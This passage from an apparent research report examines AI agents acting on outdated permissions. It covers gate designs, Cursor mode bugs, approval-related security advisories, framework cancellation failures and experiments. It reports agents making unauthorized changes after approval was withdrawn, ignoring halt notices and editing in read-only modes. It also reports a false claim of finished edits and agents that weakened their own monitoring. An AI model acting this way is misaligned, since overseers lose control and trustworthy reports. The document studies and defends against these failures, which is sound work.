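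A shield can itself be out of date. Pranger and Könighofer's software calculates the risks once, before training begins, from a model of the environment. If the environment or the safety rule changes later, someone has to recalculate the risks. The 2022 shield did its calculations during the game and could update them after the opponent moved. That took less than a second when the shield looked up to 17 steps ahead, but it was not guaranteed to finish before the next decision.

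### Mode confusion

People who work with automated machines can also lose track of what a machine will do with their commands. In *mode confusion*, a machine responds to the same input differently in different modes, and its operator acts on a mistaken belief about which mode it is in. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson gives a more general account, in which every controller, human or automatic, relies on a *process model*, a picture of the controlled system's current state and how that state can change. Accidents can follow when the process model no longer matches the system. A planner's belief about the gate is part of its process model.

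On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan. The official account is the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). While flying the approach by hand, the first officer accidentally triggered a lever that selected go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its path. The crew then engaged the autopilots with go-around mode still active. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to continue the descent.

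The horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, moved the other way, to its full nose-up position. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, it began to move about three seconds after the crew engaged the autopilot. The crew continued the approach without realizing what was happening. An automatic protection function then added thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to abandon the landing, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

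The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve factors in the crash. Among them, the crew didn't sufficiently understand the mode change or what happens when a pilot overrides the autopilot, partly because descriptions in the manufacturer's manual were unclear. The aircraft also had no warning that directly alerted the crew to the stabilizer's abnormal position. Mode confusion doesn't explain the crash by itself, since other factors included the design of the lever and the captain's delay in taking control.

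The first officer's commands were only partly carried out. The elevators, the smaller surfaces that the control wheel moves, worked against the stabilizer, and the crew could feel strong resistance without learning its cause. A gate that alters an agent's actions without reporting the change can leave a planner in a similar position. The planner needs to know what the current mode does to its commands as well as the mode's name. The same kind of error is possible in coding assistants with separate modes for planning and editing.

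### Safety for any planner belief

Designers can sometimes keep a wrong process model from doing permanent harm. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, prove such a result for a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at an uncrewed lunar base. A foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI system) plans the work partly from an inventory record that may be wrong. Most of the rover's actions are reversible. If it reaches for a spare part that isn't there, it loses a few seconds. Two kinds of action are irreversible. Removing a module from a powered unit ruins the connector, and handing over cargo locks it in place. The removal also needs approval from Earth, which takes about five minutes.

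The rover's gate keeps its own list of relevant facts and marks each as true, false or undecided. Trusted initial information and physical measurements can change the list, but the inventory record and the planner cannot. The gate then applies a different rule to each class of action:

- It runs a reversible action unless it knows that one of the action's preconditions is false.
- It runs an irreversible action only if it knows that every precondition is true.

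If the planner proposes an irreversible action while some preconditions are undecided, the gate selects the set of measurements that would settle them using the fewest resources. Approval from Earth counts as a precondition, and only a request to Earth can settle it.

By the theorem, no irreversible action ever runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory is. This holds because the entries in the gate's list are correct at the start, each measurement adds only correct entries, and each action changes only the facts it is supposed to change. Immediately before acting, the gate also rereads anything that can change by itself. Every entry is therefore correct when the gate checks it, so an irreversible action that passes the check has true preconditions.

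The proof assumes that the initial information is true, that conclusive measurements are right, that the description of what each action changes is complete, and that nothing changes between the final reading and the action. In the model, Earth's decision is also fixed for the whole mission, so Earth never withdraws an approval. To cover revocable permissions, the gate would have to add them to the facts it rereads immediately before acting, which is the same requirement as checking authority at the commit.

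Huang and colleagues ran 21,000 simplified trials with error-free measurements. In some, every inventory entry was false, and in others, the experimenters tampered with every plan that contained an irreversible action. The gate let through no irreversible action with a false precondition. A gate that applied the lenient rule to all actions let such an action through in about 7% of trials.

In 58 runs of a detailed rover simulation, the planner was the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It proposed an irreversible action with undecided preconditions 19 times in normal operation, and the experimenters inserted four more. The gate withheld all 23. In 36 runs under the lenient rule, all 21 such proposals went ahead, and eight were hazardous. About 0.7% of the simulated rover's sensor readings were wrong. In separate trials, no hazardous action occurred at error rates up to 2%, and two occurred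 in 1,000 trials at 5%.

The theorem doesn't limit the time a wrong belief can waste. On one delivery, the gate required the rover to read a label before handing over its cargo. The reading took 5.7 seconds but required an empty gripper, and the rover had already picked up the cargo on the planner's command. Putting it back, reading the label and picking it up again took about eight minutes. Over nine of the harder missions, the median time was 991 seconds, compared with 801 under the lenient rule and 1,098 under a rule that verified the preconditions of every action. In the simplified trials, the median number of planning rounds rose from four with an entirely correct inventory to eight with an entirely false one.

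### Thinking while the world moves

These mission times exclude the planner's computing time, because Huang and colleagues stopped the mission clock during each call to the model. The calls took a total of 744 seconds in the median run. On a real rover mission, equipment could fail and Earth could set below the horizon during that time.

*Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) considers a robot that drives through a building among pedestrians while a small language model, Qwen3-4B, interprets a sign about a closed corridor or a delivery request. This can take most of a minute or longer on the robot's computer, and the pedestrians keep moving in the meantime. Stopping for the whole time would make the robot late, but the longer it follows its old plan, the less that plan reflects where people now are.

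A *staleness deadline* is the latest moment at which the robot can switch from following its plan to braking without coming too close to anyone. For each candidate switch time *s*, up to 10 seconds ahead, the software predicts the movements of the robot and the pedestrians until the robot has stopped. It accepts *s* if, at every moment *t* it checks while the robot is moving:

d(s, t) − r(t) − Δ(s, t) ≥ 0

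Here *d* is the predicted gap between the robot and the nearest pedestrian, *r* allows for error in predicting the pedestrian, and Δ allows for the robot straying from its predicted path. A similar test covers walls. The deadline is the largest *s* that passes. At the deadline, the robot brakes whether or not the language model has answered. If an answer comes earlier, the robot adopts the new route only after that route passes the same test.

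Iqbal sets the allowances from past prediction errors, making them large enough to cover all but a chosen fraction of simulated cases. A lease gives certainty because the server has committed to blocking changes until it expires. Nothing similar constrains pedestrians, so the staleness deadline is a prediction with a known failure rate, and that rate holds only if they behave as they did in the calibration data.

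In 81,000 simulated missions with recorded model answers, the robot never hit a wall or a person while moving. When the model answered immediately, 25% of sign missions and 37% of delivery missions involved a wrong decision. With full reasoning, the figures fell to 1% and 2%. In one setting, driving until the deadline produced 64% fewer late arrivals than stopping whenever the model was thinking. When other work slowed the robot's computer, short reasoning led to too many wrong decisions and full reasoning to too many late arrivals. Only intermediate limits on reasoning met the targets of at most 5% wrong and 10% late.

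Stopping was not always harmless. The simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stationary robot in 23% of missions in the main round and in 32% of 600 further missions, in which the robot's computer controlled a simulated robot in real time. Real people would presumably step aside more often. But a gate that refuses every action when it is uncertain similarly relies on inaction being safe, which can be false if the agent is halfway through moving a database.

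### Plans that carry their own conditions

A plan can expire for reasons other than time. In *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), a language model chooses driving plans in advance, and each plan has a time limit, *validity conditions* that must stay true, *abort conditions* that end the plan if they become true, and a fallback action. A plan might require a gap of at least 12 metres to the car ahead, and end if a collision is less than two seconds away at current speeds. At every step, the software checks the conditions, the time limit and a score for how far traffic has departed from the forecast. If any check fails, the software takes the fallback action and requests a new plan from the model.

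Qiu and Schotten tested this on a simulated three-lane highway with the model GPT-5.4 mini. They measured "effective lag", the time the model calls take minus the time the plan covers:

| Time the plan covers | Effective lag | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | 1.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 50.0 km/h |

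Effective lag falls mostly because of how it is defined. Adding the two times together shows that the calls took about four seconds in every row, so a plan has to cover at least that long to last until the next one is ready. A negative lag doesn't mean the plan rests on newer information. The fall in speed is a real drawback, which Qiu and Schotten attribute to outdated plans making the car drive more cautiously.

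The experiment provides little evidence about safety. Each setting had ten runs of 20 one-second steps, and none of the runs in the table ended in a collision. With ten runs out of ten collision-free, the true rate could be as low as 72%. The same model also avoided collisions when it chose each action directly, without stored plans. Qiu and Schotten credit the validity and abort conditions with keeping the car safe, partly because switching off the score for departures from the forecast caused no collisions. But they never switched off the conditions themselves, so the test cannot show that the conditions prevented any collisions.

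The same design would suit an agent working behind a gate. The release agent's plan could include the condition "production is writable", and ordinary software could check it before each step, so the language model wouldn't have to remember it. The check would catch only changes covered by a written condition. Qiu and Schotten's conditions can refer to the gap ahead, the time to a collision and the departure score, so a change in anything else ends a plan only if it affects one of these. A separate condition is needed to detect when a restriction has been lifted. After the refusal at call 14, the agent's new plan was to test on staging, and that plan remained valid when the freeze ended. An abort condition such as "production is writable again" would have stopped it at call 25.

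## Reports and defects from deployed agents

The release agent is a made-up example, but users of coding assistants have reported both of its errors. Many of the reports concern Cursor, which has three modes. It can edit files and run commands in Agent mode, but it should leave the code alone in Ask mode, where it answers questions, and in Plan mode, where it drafts a plan. On Cursor's public forum, some users report that it refuses to edit in Agent mode, and others that it edits in Plan mode. Cursor's staff confirmed several of these as known problems. The threads show that the failures happen, and sometimes how, but they don't give a failure rate because people rarely post about sessions that went well.

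### Refusing to edit in Agent mode

In *Cursor CLI Agent mode appears enabled, but assistant remains stuck in Ask/read-only*, a user describes a chat that appeared to be in Agent mode, but the assistant kept saying it had "a read-only restriction in this thread" and gave the user instructions to carry out by hand. Telling it that Agent mode was on didn't help at first. A staff member explained that the mode shown on the screen can differ from the one in the system prompt. Another user reported the same fault in *Mode dropdown shows Agent but assistant is stuck in Plan/Ask mode*, where the model kept receiving reminders that Plan mode was active.

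Staff traced the mismatch to switching modes within one chat and noted in *GPT-5.4 thinks its in ask mode even in agent mode* that it affected several models. Starting a new chat in Agent mode reliably worked around the problem, but the user in *Cursor is in Ask mode even though Agent Mode is selected* lost the old conversation's context by doing so.

If only the assistant's belief is wrong, correcting it should be enough, and in one case it was. The user in *Agent mode thinks its in Ask mode* told the assistant that it was in Agent mode, and it began making changes although the user hadn't touched the mode selector. The software had apparently allowed edits all along, so this was a clear case of a stale restriction. The user of the command-line version had to repeat the correction before it worked. Developers train models to give system instructions more weight than a user's messages, and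 here the system instructions were wrong.

Two threads with nearly the same complaint describe different faults. In *Cloud Agent stuck in Ask Mode*, a user removed the "Ask" label from the prompt of an agent running on Cursor's servers, but the stored mode stayed at Ask. The assistant was right about its mode, and the screen was misleading. The user had to start a new agent because Cursor had disabled the mode-switching tool for such agents. In *Stays in "Ask" mode after switching back to "Agent"*, from August 2025, the assistant treated its mode as Agent and reported making changes, but it had only printed code in the chat. This fault is closer to a stale permission, and the user got a false report of finished work instead of a refusal.

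All of these look from the outside like an assistant stuck in Ask mode. Telling them apart requires comparing the mode on the screen, which is the only one most users can see, with the mode in the model's instructions and the mode the software enforces.

### Editing in Plan mode

Matveenko, using a November 2025 version of Cursor, twice corrected a proposed plan, but the agent started making the changes instead of revising the plan. The edits failed, and the agent kept looking for other ways to edit the files. In *Agent doesn't realize what mode it's on*, a user began ending every prompt by stating the mode, because the assistant kept trying to change code in Ask and Plan modes.

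In other reports, the edits went through. *Plan mode triggers code changes* describes this, as does Pineiro's *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*. Staff replied that Plan mode didn't reliably stay read-only, especially in long conversations, where the model was more likely to lose the constraint. They later told Pineiro that an update had fixed the problem, and they also reported a fix for the command-line assistant stuck in read-only mode, so these threads describe older versions. The successful edits show that the gate in those versions didn't refuse every edit in Plan mode.

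Such edits may also have causes other than an outdated belief. In December 2025, the user behind *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed* posted bug reports that the assistant had written. According to these reports, reminders that Plan mode was active appeared throughout the conversation, including immediately before the assistant tried to install packages and delete lines from a deployed file. The user cancelled the installation, and the deletion failed because it needed an administrator's password. In a later incident, several edits succeeded.

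The assistant said the "root cause" was that it had become "solution-focused" and put the technical problem ahead of the mode. The user, who had watched the mode button change from Plan to Agent without touching it, suspected a hidden switch in the software. If the user was right, the gate had started to allow edits and the reminder was out of date. But the model could also have known its mode and misread an ordinary request as an instruction to start. The reminder barred edits "until explicitly instructed", but it also included an instruction to work out what the user wanted and to begin executing the plan if that was the user's wish.

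The assistant's explanation can't settle this, because a model writes such an account afterwards from the text of the conversation, and this one couldn't see Cursor's code. Logs may not distinguish an outdated belief from over-persistence or misread instructions either. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring.

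### How the mode reaches the model

A product can put a read-only mode into effect in several ways, and only some of them stop anything.

| Method | What the model learns | What the method enforces |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder in the prompt | The mode, if the reminder is current | Nothing |
| Removing tools from the model's list | Which tools it can call | Blocks those tools, though a shell command may do the same job |
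| A check on each call | Nothing, until the check refuses a call | Blocks the calls that the check covers |
| A sandbox run by the operating system | Nothing, until an operation fails | Blocks writes by scripts as well |

Developers have to keep these methods in agreement, and the methods change between versions of a product. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (Ronacher, 2025) describes how Claude Code worked at the time. The software repeatedly reminded the agent that it was in read-only mode, but the tools for writing files remained available, and the model used one of them to write its plan. Ronacher found no enforcement beyond these reminders. He normally ran Claude Code with all permissions granted, so he may have missed checks that other users would have met.

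Anthropic's current documentation describes checks outside the model. In plan mode, Claude Code sends most file edits the model requests to the application for a decision, even if a standing rule would otherwise allow them. The main agent can't get around this restriction by delegating, because the agents it starts inherit plan mode. Where an automatic review mode is available, a second model judges shell commands that no standing rule approves. Plan mode therefore leaves some calls that could change a file to a person or the application, and others to a model that can make mistakes, rather than refusing them all.

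Even when a developer forbids writes to a folder, a script that the agent runs can still change the files there unless a sandbox stops it. Claude Code blocks only its own file tools and the shell commands it recognizes as writing to the folder.

The documentation also describes a mode change that nobody directly requests. If an application switches a session in automatic mode to a model that doesn't support that mode, Claude Code moves the session to its default mode and notifies the application. Switching back to the first model doesn't restore automatic mode. An application that ignores the notice will keep the wrong mode on record, and the planner may too.

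### Approvals that did not cover the action

Vendors report flaws in the gate itself in security advisories, which they publish when they fix a vulnerability. In a larger study of agents whose permission lapses, Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen advisories for Cursor, Claude Code and an agent called OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a corrected version, an approval or standing permission, and a lasting effect that the approval or permission did not cover. The rules excluded errors in interpreting commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran without any approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four ambiguous advisories. A language-model agent applied the same rules separately and agreed on 18 of 21 inclusion decisions.

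In twelve of the seventeen cases, the product did more than the person had approved, even though nothing had changed between the approval and the action. It might show a command without some of its arguments and then run it in full, or apply an approval for one folder or machine to another. Rereading the gate state wouldn't have helped, because the approval had never covered the action. In six of these cases, the fix made the product record the approval in more detail or show the approver more.

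In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. The changes were to:

- the contents of an approved script
- the program that a command's name referred to
- the folder that a link pointed to
- a configuration entry
- the operator's policy, which became stricter while an action waited in a queue

Vendors classified four of these five as check-then-act errors, but none of the other twelve. Most of the seventeen fixes check the relevant fact when the action runs. The fix for the queued action rechecks the policy when the product hands the action over, which is still before the action runs.

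An agent that knew its permissions exactly could still have triggered these flaws, because the product applied an approval too broadly or for too long. This kind of flaw can also occur without a language model. Santos-Grueiro points to a similar one from 2024 in Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. The flaw let users rerun a build after someone had revoked the approval for its script.

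Some agent frameworks guard against part of the problem. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, looks up the approval decision when the tool runs and ties it to the call and its arguments. That helps when the arguments differ from the approved ones, but it doesn't detect changes to the contents of a script whose name stays the same.

Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, and all seventeen describe flaws that somebody found, fixed and published. The twelve-to-five split therefore doesn't show which kind of flaw is more common in agents generally, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't estimate a failure rate.

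### What continues after a stop

An agent may be doing several things when a person asks it to wait or stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six open-source agent frameworks stop all of them. Each test was a small program with no language model, in which an action added a line to a log so Khan could see whether the action ran, when, and how many times. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test.

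One test paused for human approval while another branch of the same step contained an action. A second test performed an action, paused for approval, and checked whether the action ran again when work resumed. The remaining tests cancelled a run or let it time out during an action.

| Framework | Action beside the approval request ran during the pause | Earlier action ran again on resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect despite a timeout |
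|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No such gate | Not tested | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph repeats completed actions because it reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, as its documentation explains. The three frameworks that passed this test keep the results of finished work. In the Python frameworks, the cancellation failures occurred when a tool ran in a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. CrewAI reported its timeout only after the action had finished, so the calling program waited past the deadline and the action still took effect. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids one version of the problem by refusing to attach a timeout to a tool it can't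 interrupt.

Late actions like these leave the planner with a false record, because the framework has reported that the run stopped. The planner therefore has less reason to check before trying again than in the release agent's case, where the lost connection signaled that the outcome was uncertain.

The approval failure affects only actions in the same step as the approval request. Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request. All 577 actions in the same step as the request ran while the workflow was paused for approval. None of the 331 unrelated actions in later steps ran during the pause, and neither did any of the 363 actions that came after the request on its own branch.

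Whether that is a defect depends on what a pause should cover. LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the execution of the graph, meaning the whole workflow, and Khan argues that operators will take this to include neighbouring branches. Khan calls the result a mismatch with reasonable expectations and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug. Some actions make sense only if another one is approved, so giving each action that needs approval its own gate, as a developer might suggest, may not be enough. For example, an agent might request approval for a refund and, in the same turn, send the customer a message confirming it. If a person then rejects the refund, the message has already gone.

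Khan then measured how often language models produce this arrangement. The pattern was a consequential action, such as a deletion or a transfer, requested together with at least one harmless lookup. Over ten tasks written for the purpose, GPT-4o produced it in 14% of the runs in which it requested the action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. Khan took three tasks that produced the pattern most readily and connected four models to a LangGraph workflow:

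| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Every time a model grouped the approval request with the action, the action ran during the pause. The set-up nearly guaranteed this, because the workflow put the two calls on separate branches. The total of 215 in 1,200 therefore measures how often these four models group their calls on three chosen tasks, not how often deployed agents fail. Newer models have since replaced all four.

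The risk varied widely across other tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks built by other researchers. None of the 71 sets of calls that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, but GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that called for two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. A model's habit of taking one action at a time on some tasks therefore doesn't protect a workflow that calls for two.

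Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found thirteen reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Five were about parallel approval requests, six about repeated work after a resume, and two about cancellation. No user reported that a neighbouring action had taken effect while they were deciding whether to approve another. Khan suggests that an operator may never notice when this happens, which is plausible, but the approval failure still has no documented case outside the experiments.

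### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that must release each action before the tool performs it. The tool sends an identifier for the run and an idempotency key for the action. SoundGate then goes through its rules in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in that run, it refuses the repeat.
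3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses it again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

The framework may still start a neighbouring branch during a pause or rerun a step afterwards, but the tool does nothing without a release. A tool that is still running after its run is cancelled can finish its calculations, but SoundGate then blocks the action. Branches that only read data continue as usual.

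SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had found in the six frameworks. In the 1,200 runs with live models, no action took effect during the pause. To see whether the gate interfered with permitted work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench tasks with and without it, approving every action immediately. All 20 actions that the agent submitted went ahead, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. Scores differed on eight of the 20 tasks, some higher with the gate and some lower, which Khan attributes to random variation in the models. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a small effect on success.

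The delay depends on how SoundGate stores its records. When it kept them in memory, it took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per action on a workstation. When it wrote each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash couldn't erase it, it took roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Both delays are short compared with the time a model takes to choose an action.

Connecting the tools is a bigger burden than the delay. The connecting code is only 22 lines in Python and 42 in JavaScript, but developers must find every tool that can change something and route it through the gate, because any tool they miss bypasses it. Khan shows that Linux can close this gap by blocking a tool's other network connections and its writes to files, so a missed tool fails visibly instead of acting without approval. If SoundGate is unavailable, no action that depends on it can proceed. If nobody answers an approval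 request, the action waits indefinitely unless the operator adds a time limit.

The gate itself also needs testing. During development, Khan found that resubmitting a held action could release it twice, the kind of error SoundGate is meant to prevent. He fixed this and used formal methods to check a model of the gate's logic.

Like MasuGate, SoundGate controls actions without correcting the planner's belief. None of its rules checks whether the facts behind an approval still hold. If a script changes after someone approves it, SoundGate would still release the action under the same key. It would therefore not by itself have prevented the five failures in which an approval stayed in effect after a change.

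## Experiments in which permission is withdrawn during a task

A forum thread rarely shows what an assistant had been told about its permissions when it went wrong, but in an experiment the researcher controls when a permission changes and what the agent is told about it. Santos-Grueiro, who collected the advisories, also ran a series of such experiments on five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

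### Silent changes, notices and a status tool

The main study had eighteen tasks, each requiring a lasting change to a local service. The agent read some information, prepared the change and then wrote it. Its system prompt allowed the change only while the approval, and the conditions under which the owner had given it, still held.

When the agent's first preparation or write call returned, the owner changed one of these facts. For example, the owner might withdraw the approval, update the record it referred to, or cancel the agent's run. Santos-Grueiro compared three conditions:

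- *Silent*: the agent received no signal.
- *Notice*: a factual notice of the change came with the result of the preparation call.
- *Status tool*: the agent received no notice but could query the current status at any time.

Each task ran with two different changes in each condition, so each model had 36 runs per condition. In these runs, the service applied the write without checking whether the agent still had permission, so a stale permission could lead directly to an unauthorized change. Santos-Grueiro identified unauthorized changes from the owners' and services' logs, regardless of what the model said it had done.

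The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete and an unauthorized change in place. The last column shows how often the agent used the status tool after the change, in the condition where it had one.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs with a status query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
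| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable's denominators are smaller because Anthropic's API declined 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study. It classed the requests as cybersecurity, a category that also covers harmless security work. The API declined every run of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's figures come from a different mix of tasks. The permission changes don't seem to have caused the refusals, since the API declined 38% of the runs with a planned change and 36% of those without one.

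Most of the models could manage the tasks when nothing changed. GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 runs, Fable completed all 46 that it answered, Gemma completed 70, and Qwen completed 55.

Santos-Grueiro planned a change for every run in the table, so the study cannot show how often permissions change during ordinary work. The tasks were synthetic, and each ran only once for each combination of change and condition.

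### Changes the agents could have discovered

In the silent condition, the agent's ordinary reading and waiting tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes, such as a new version of the record. The other 22 withdrew the approval or cancelled the run or branch the agent was working in.

An agent that finished the task after one of those 22 changes acted without authority, however careful it had been. Such runs make up 17 of GPT's 25 unauthorized completions and 21 of Sonnet's 30. They provide little evidence about the models' judgement and mainly show what happens when neither the agent nor the service can detect that permission has been withdrawn.

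The 14 discoverable changes are a better test of the models. GPT finished the task without authority after 8 of them, Sonnet after 9, Qwen after 11 and Gemma after 13. Fable did so after 6 of the 11 it answered. The prompt required that the conditions still hold, and the agents could have reread the record before writing, but in more than half of these cases they acted on their earlier reading.

### Notices that came too late, and notices the agent ignored

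Qwen often requested the preparation and the write in the same message, so it had already requested the write when the notice came back with the preparation result. This explains 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions in the notice condition. A similar problem occurred in Khan's tests when models grouped an action with an approval request.

Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of timely notices by comparing pairs of runs, one with a notice and one without. Both runs in a pair had the same task and the same permission change, and the model had responded identically in both until the change. The notice came before any write reached the service. With the notice, unauthorized completions fell from 17 to 0 out of 20 for GPT, from 29 to 0 out of 34 for Sonnet, and from 15 to 0 out of 19 for Fable. They fell from 32 to 8 out of 32 for Gemma and from 14 to 3 out of 22 for Qwen.

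For the 14 discoverable changes, the agent could still finish the task properly after receiving a notice, for example by renewing a lapsed condition. GPT finished with valid authority in 11 of its notice runs and Sonnet in 8.

These agents had a prompt rule explaining why the notice mattered. An unexpected request to stop may have much less effect. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents run a read-only health check on a server and sent them a halt notice after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it was part of a command's output, and although they mentioned it in all 20 runs where it arrived as a message in the conversation, they still carried out the remaining commands.

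When the notice was in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. In a later test with a simulated task, it stopped in all 20 runs, while five other models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in five or fewer.

A model's willingness to stay out of a system didn't predict whether it would stop partway through a task. When a login banner barred automated access, GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 runs and Gemini in 11. Munirathinam suggests that an agent already working on a task is driven to finish it. The results may also differ from Santos-Grueiro's because the models were mostly older, or because finishing a health check does little harm.

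### Why a status tool mainly helped one model

When given a tool for querying permission status, GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell from 25 to 2. Qwen never used the tool, and its total stayed at 26. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and its total fell from 30 to 22, but the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap (68–92% without the tool and 45–75% with it).

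Querying the status didn't always prevent an unauthorized change. Fable ended 17 of its answered runs with such a change but left the status tool unused in only 14, so it must have queried the status in at least three of the 17. It may have queried only after making the change, or it may have disregarded the answer.

An agent receives a notice automatically but has to decide to check a status tool, and in the status condition nothing told it that it now needed to check. Developers can also show the planner only the permissions it currently holds, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026), it reduced blocked proposals from 84 to 67 in one set of tasks and raised them from 39 to 48 in another.

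### What the agent has to work out from a notice

An agent may be told that something changed without being told what it may now do. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. During the task, a message announced that a file's lock had switched but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history.

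In each of 75 test cases per model, the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked before an announced switch locked it. When the models had to act without reasoning first, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 17. Without its earlier notes in the prompt, Qwen3-8B moved the file in only 10 cases, so the outdated notes were misleading it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung found in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) that stored policies can mislead agents in the same way.

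Reasoning before each action made both models more responsive to the announcements, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases, all with a file that had switched at least once before. Numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a rerun. This suggests the errors came partly from the model losing track of which switches it had already counted.

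Sometimes an agent cannot work out whether a task may continue after permission is withdrawn. Suppose a company revokes the permission it gave to a manager's agent, which had passed it on to a second agent that exports data. The export must stop if the second agent's permission came only through the manager's agent, but it may continue if the company had also authorized the second agent directly. Before the revocation, both agents can do the same things in either case, so neither can tell which case applies from what it is allowed to do.

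In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 16 pairs of cases of this kind, with opposite correct answers within each pair. Given only a short extract of the events, each of four open-weight models answered both cases correctly in at most two pairs. When they also received a trusted, up-to-date decision on the request, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. That decision nearly gave them the answer, so the high scores mainly show that the models used it. The low scores reflect missing information at least as much as weak reasoning. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, the two cases in a pair had identical extracts, so the model could not have used them to tell the cases apart. A status tool is therefore more useful if it reports whether an agent may take a given action now than if it lists recent changes.

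### Full credit for unauthorized changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether an ordinary benchmark would detect the loss of permission, using three retail tasks from τ-bench: changing an address, returning an order and cancelling one. Santos-Grueiro kept the original tools and official scorer, and added a permission that the account holder could withdraw and a tool for checking that permission. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer, and each model attempted each task once per condition.

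In one condition, the account holder withdrew permission immediately before the agent's first change to the database. When nothing checked permission at the moment of the change, GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma completed all three tasks, and Qwen completed one. All 13 runs made unauthorized changes. The official scorer still gave them full credit, because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

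The agents could not have noticed a withdrawal that late, so this result is about the scorer. In another condition, permission was withdrawn when the agent first queried it, and the reply included a notice. The four larger models all received the notice and made no unauthorized changes. Qwen never queried its permission. Three tasks are too few to estimate how many benchmark successes are unauthorized, but the test does show that a model can break a permission rule and still get a perfect score.

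### Publishing a bug fix

The coding study closely resembles the release agent's task. Agents running on the OpenHands SDK fixed one of two historical bugs in Requests, a widely used Python library, then tested the fix and published it. They needed one approval to publish to production and a separate one for staging. Under their instructions, they could check the approval's status with a named command and had to use staging if they lost approval for production.

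The approval was valid when the agent read it, and in some runs the owner then withdrew it. Each model did both tasks twice in each condition. GPT, Sonnet and Fable together gave these results:

| Production approval | Does the service check it when the agent publishes? | Outcome in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Remains valid | Yes | 12 published to production |
| Withdrawn, and the agent can see this | Yes | 12 published to staging |
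| Withdrawn silently | Yes | 11 published to staging after a refusal, 1 stopped |
| Withdrawn silently | No | 12 published to production without authority |

After the silent withdrawals, no agent checked the status before it first tried to publish, even though the instructions named the command for doing so. GPT had used the status tool in nearly every run of the service study, so its habit of checking didn't carry over to this task. The code passed the tests in every unauthorized release. In four of those runs, the agent also published to staging, but only after the production release.

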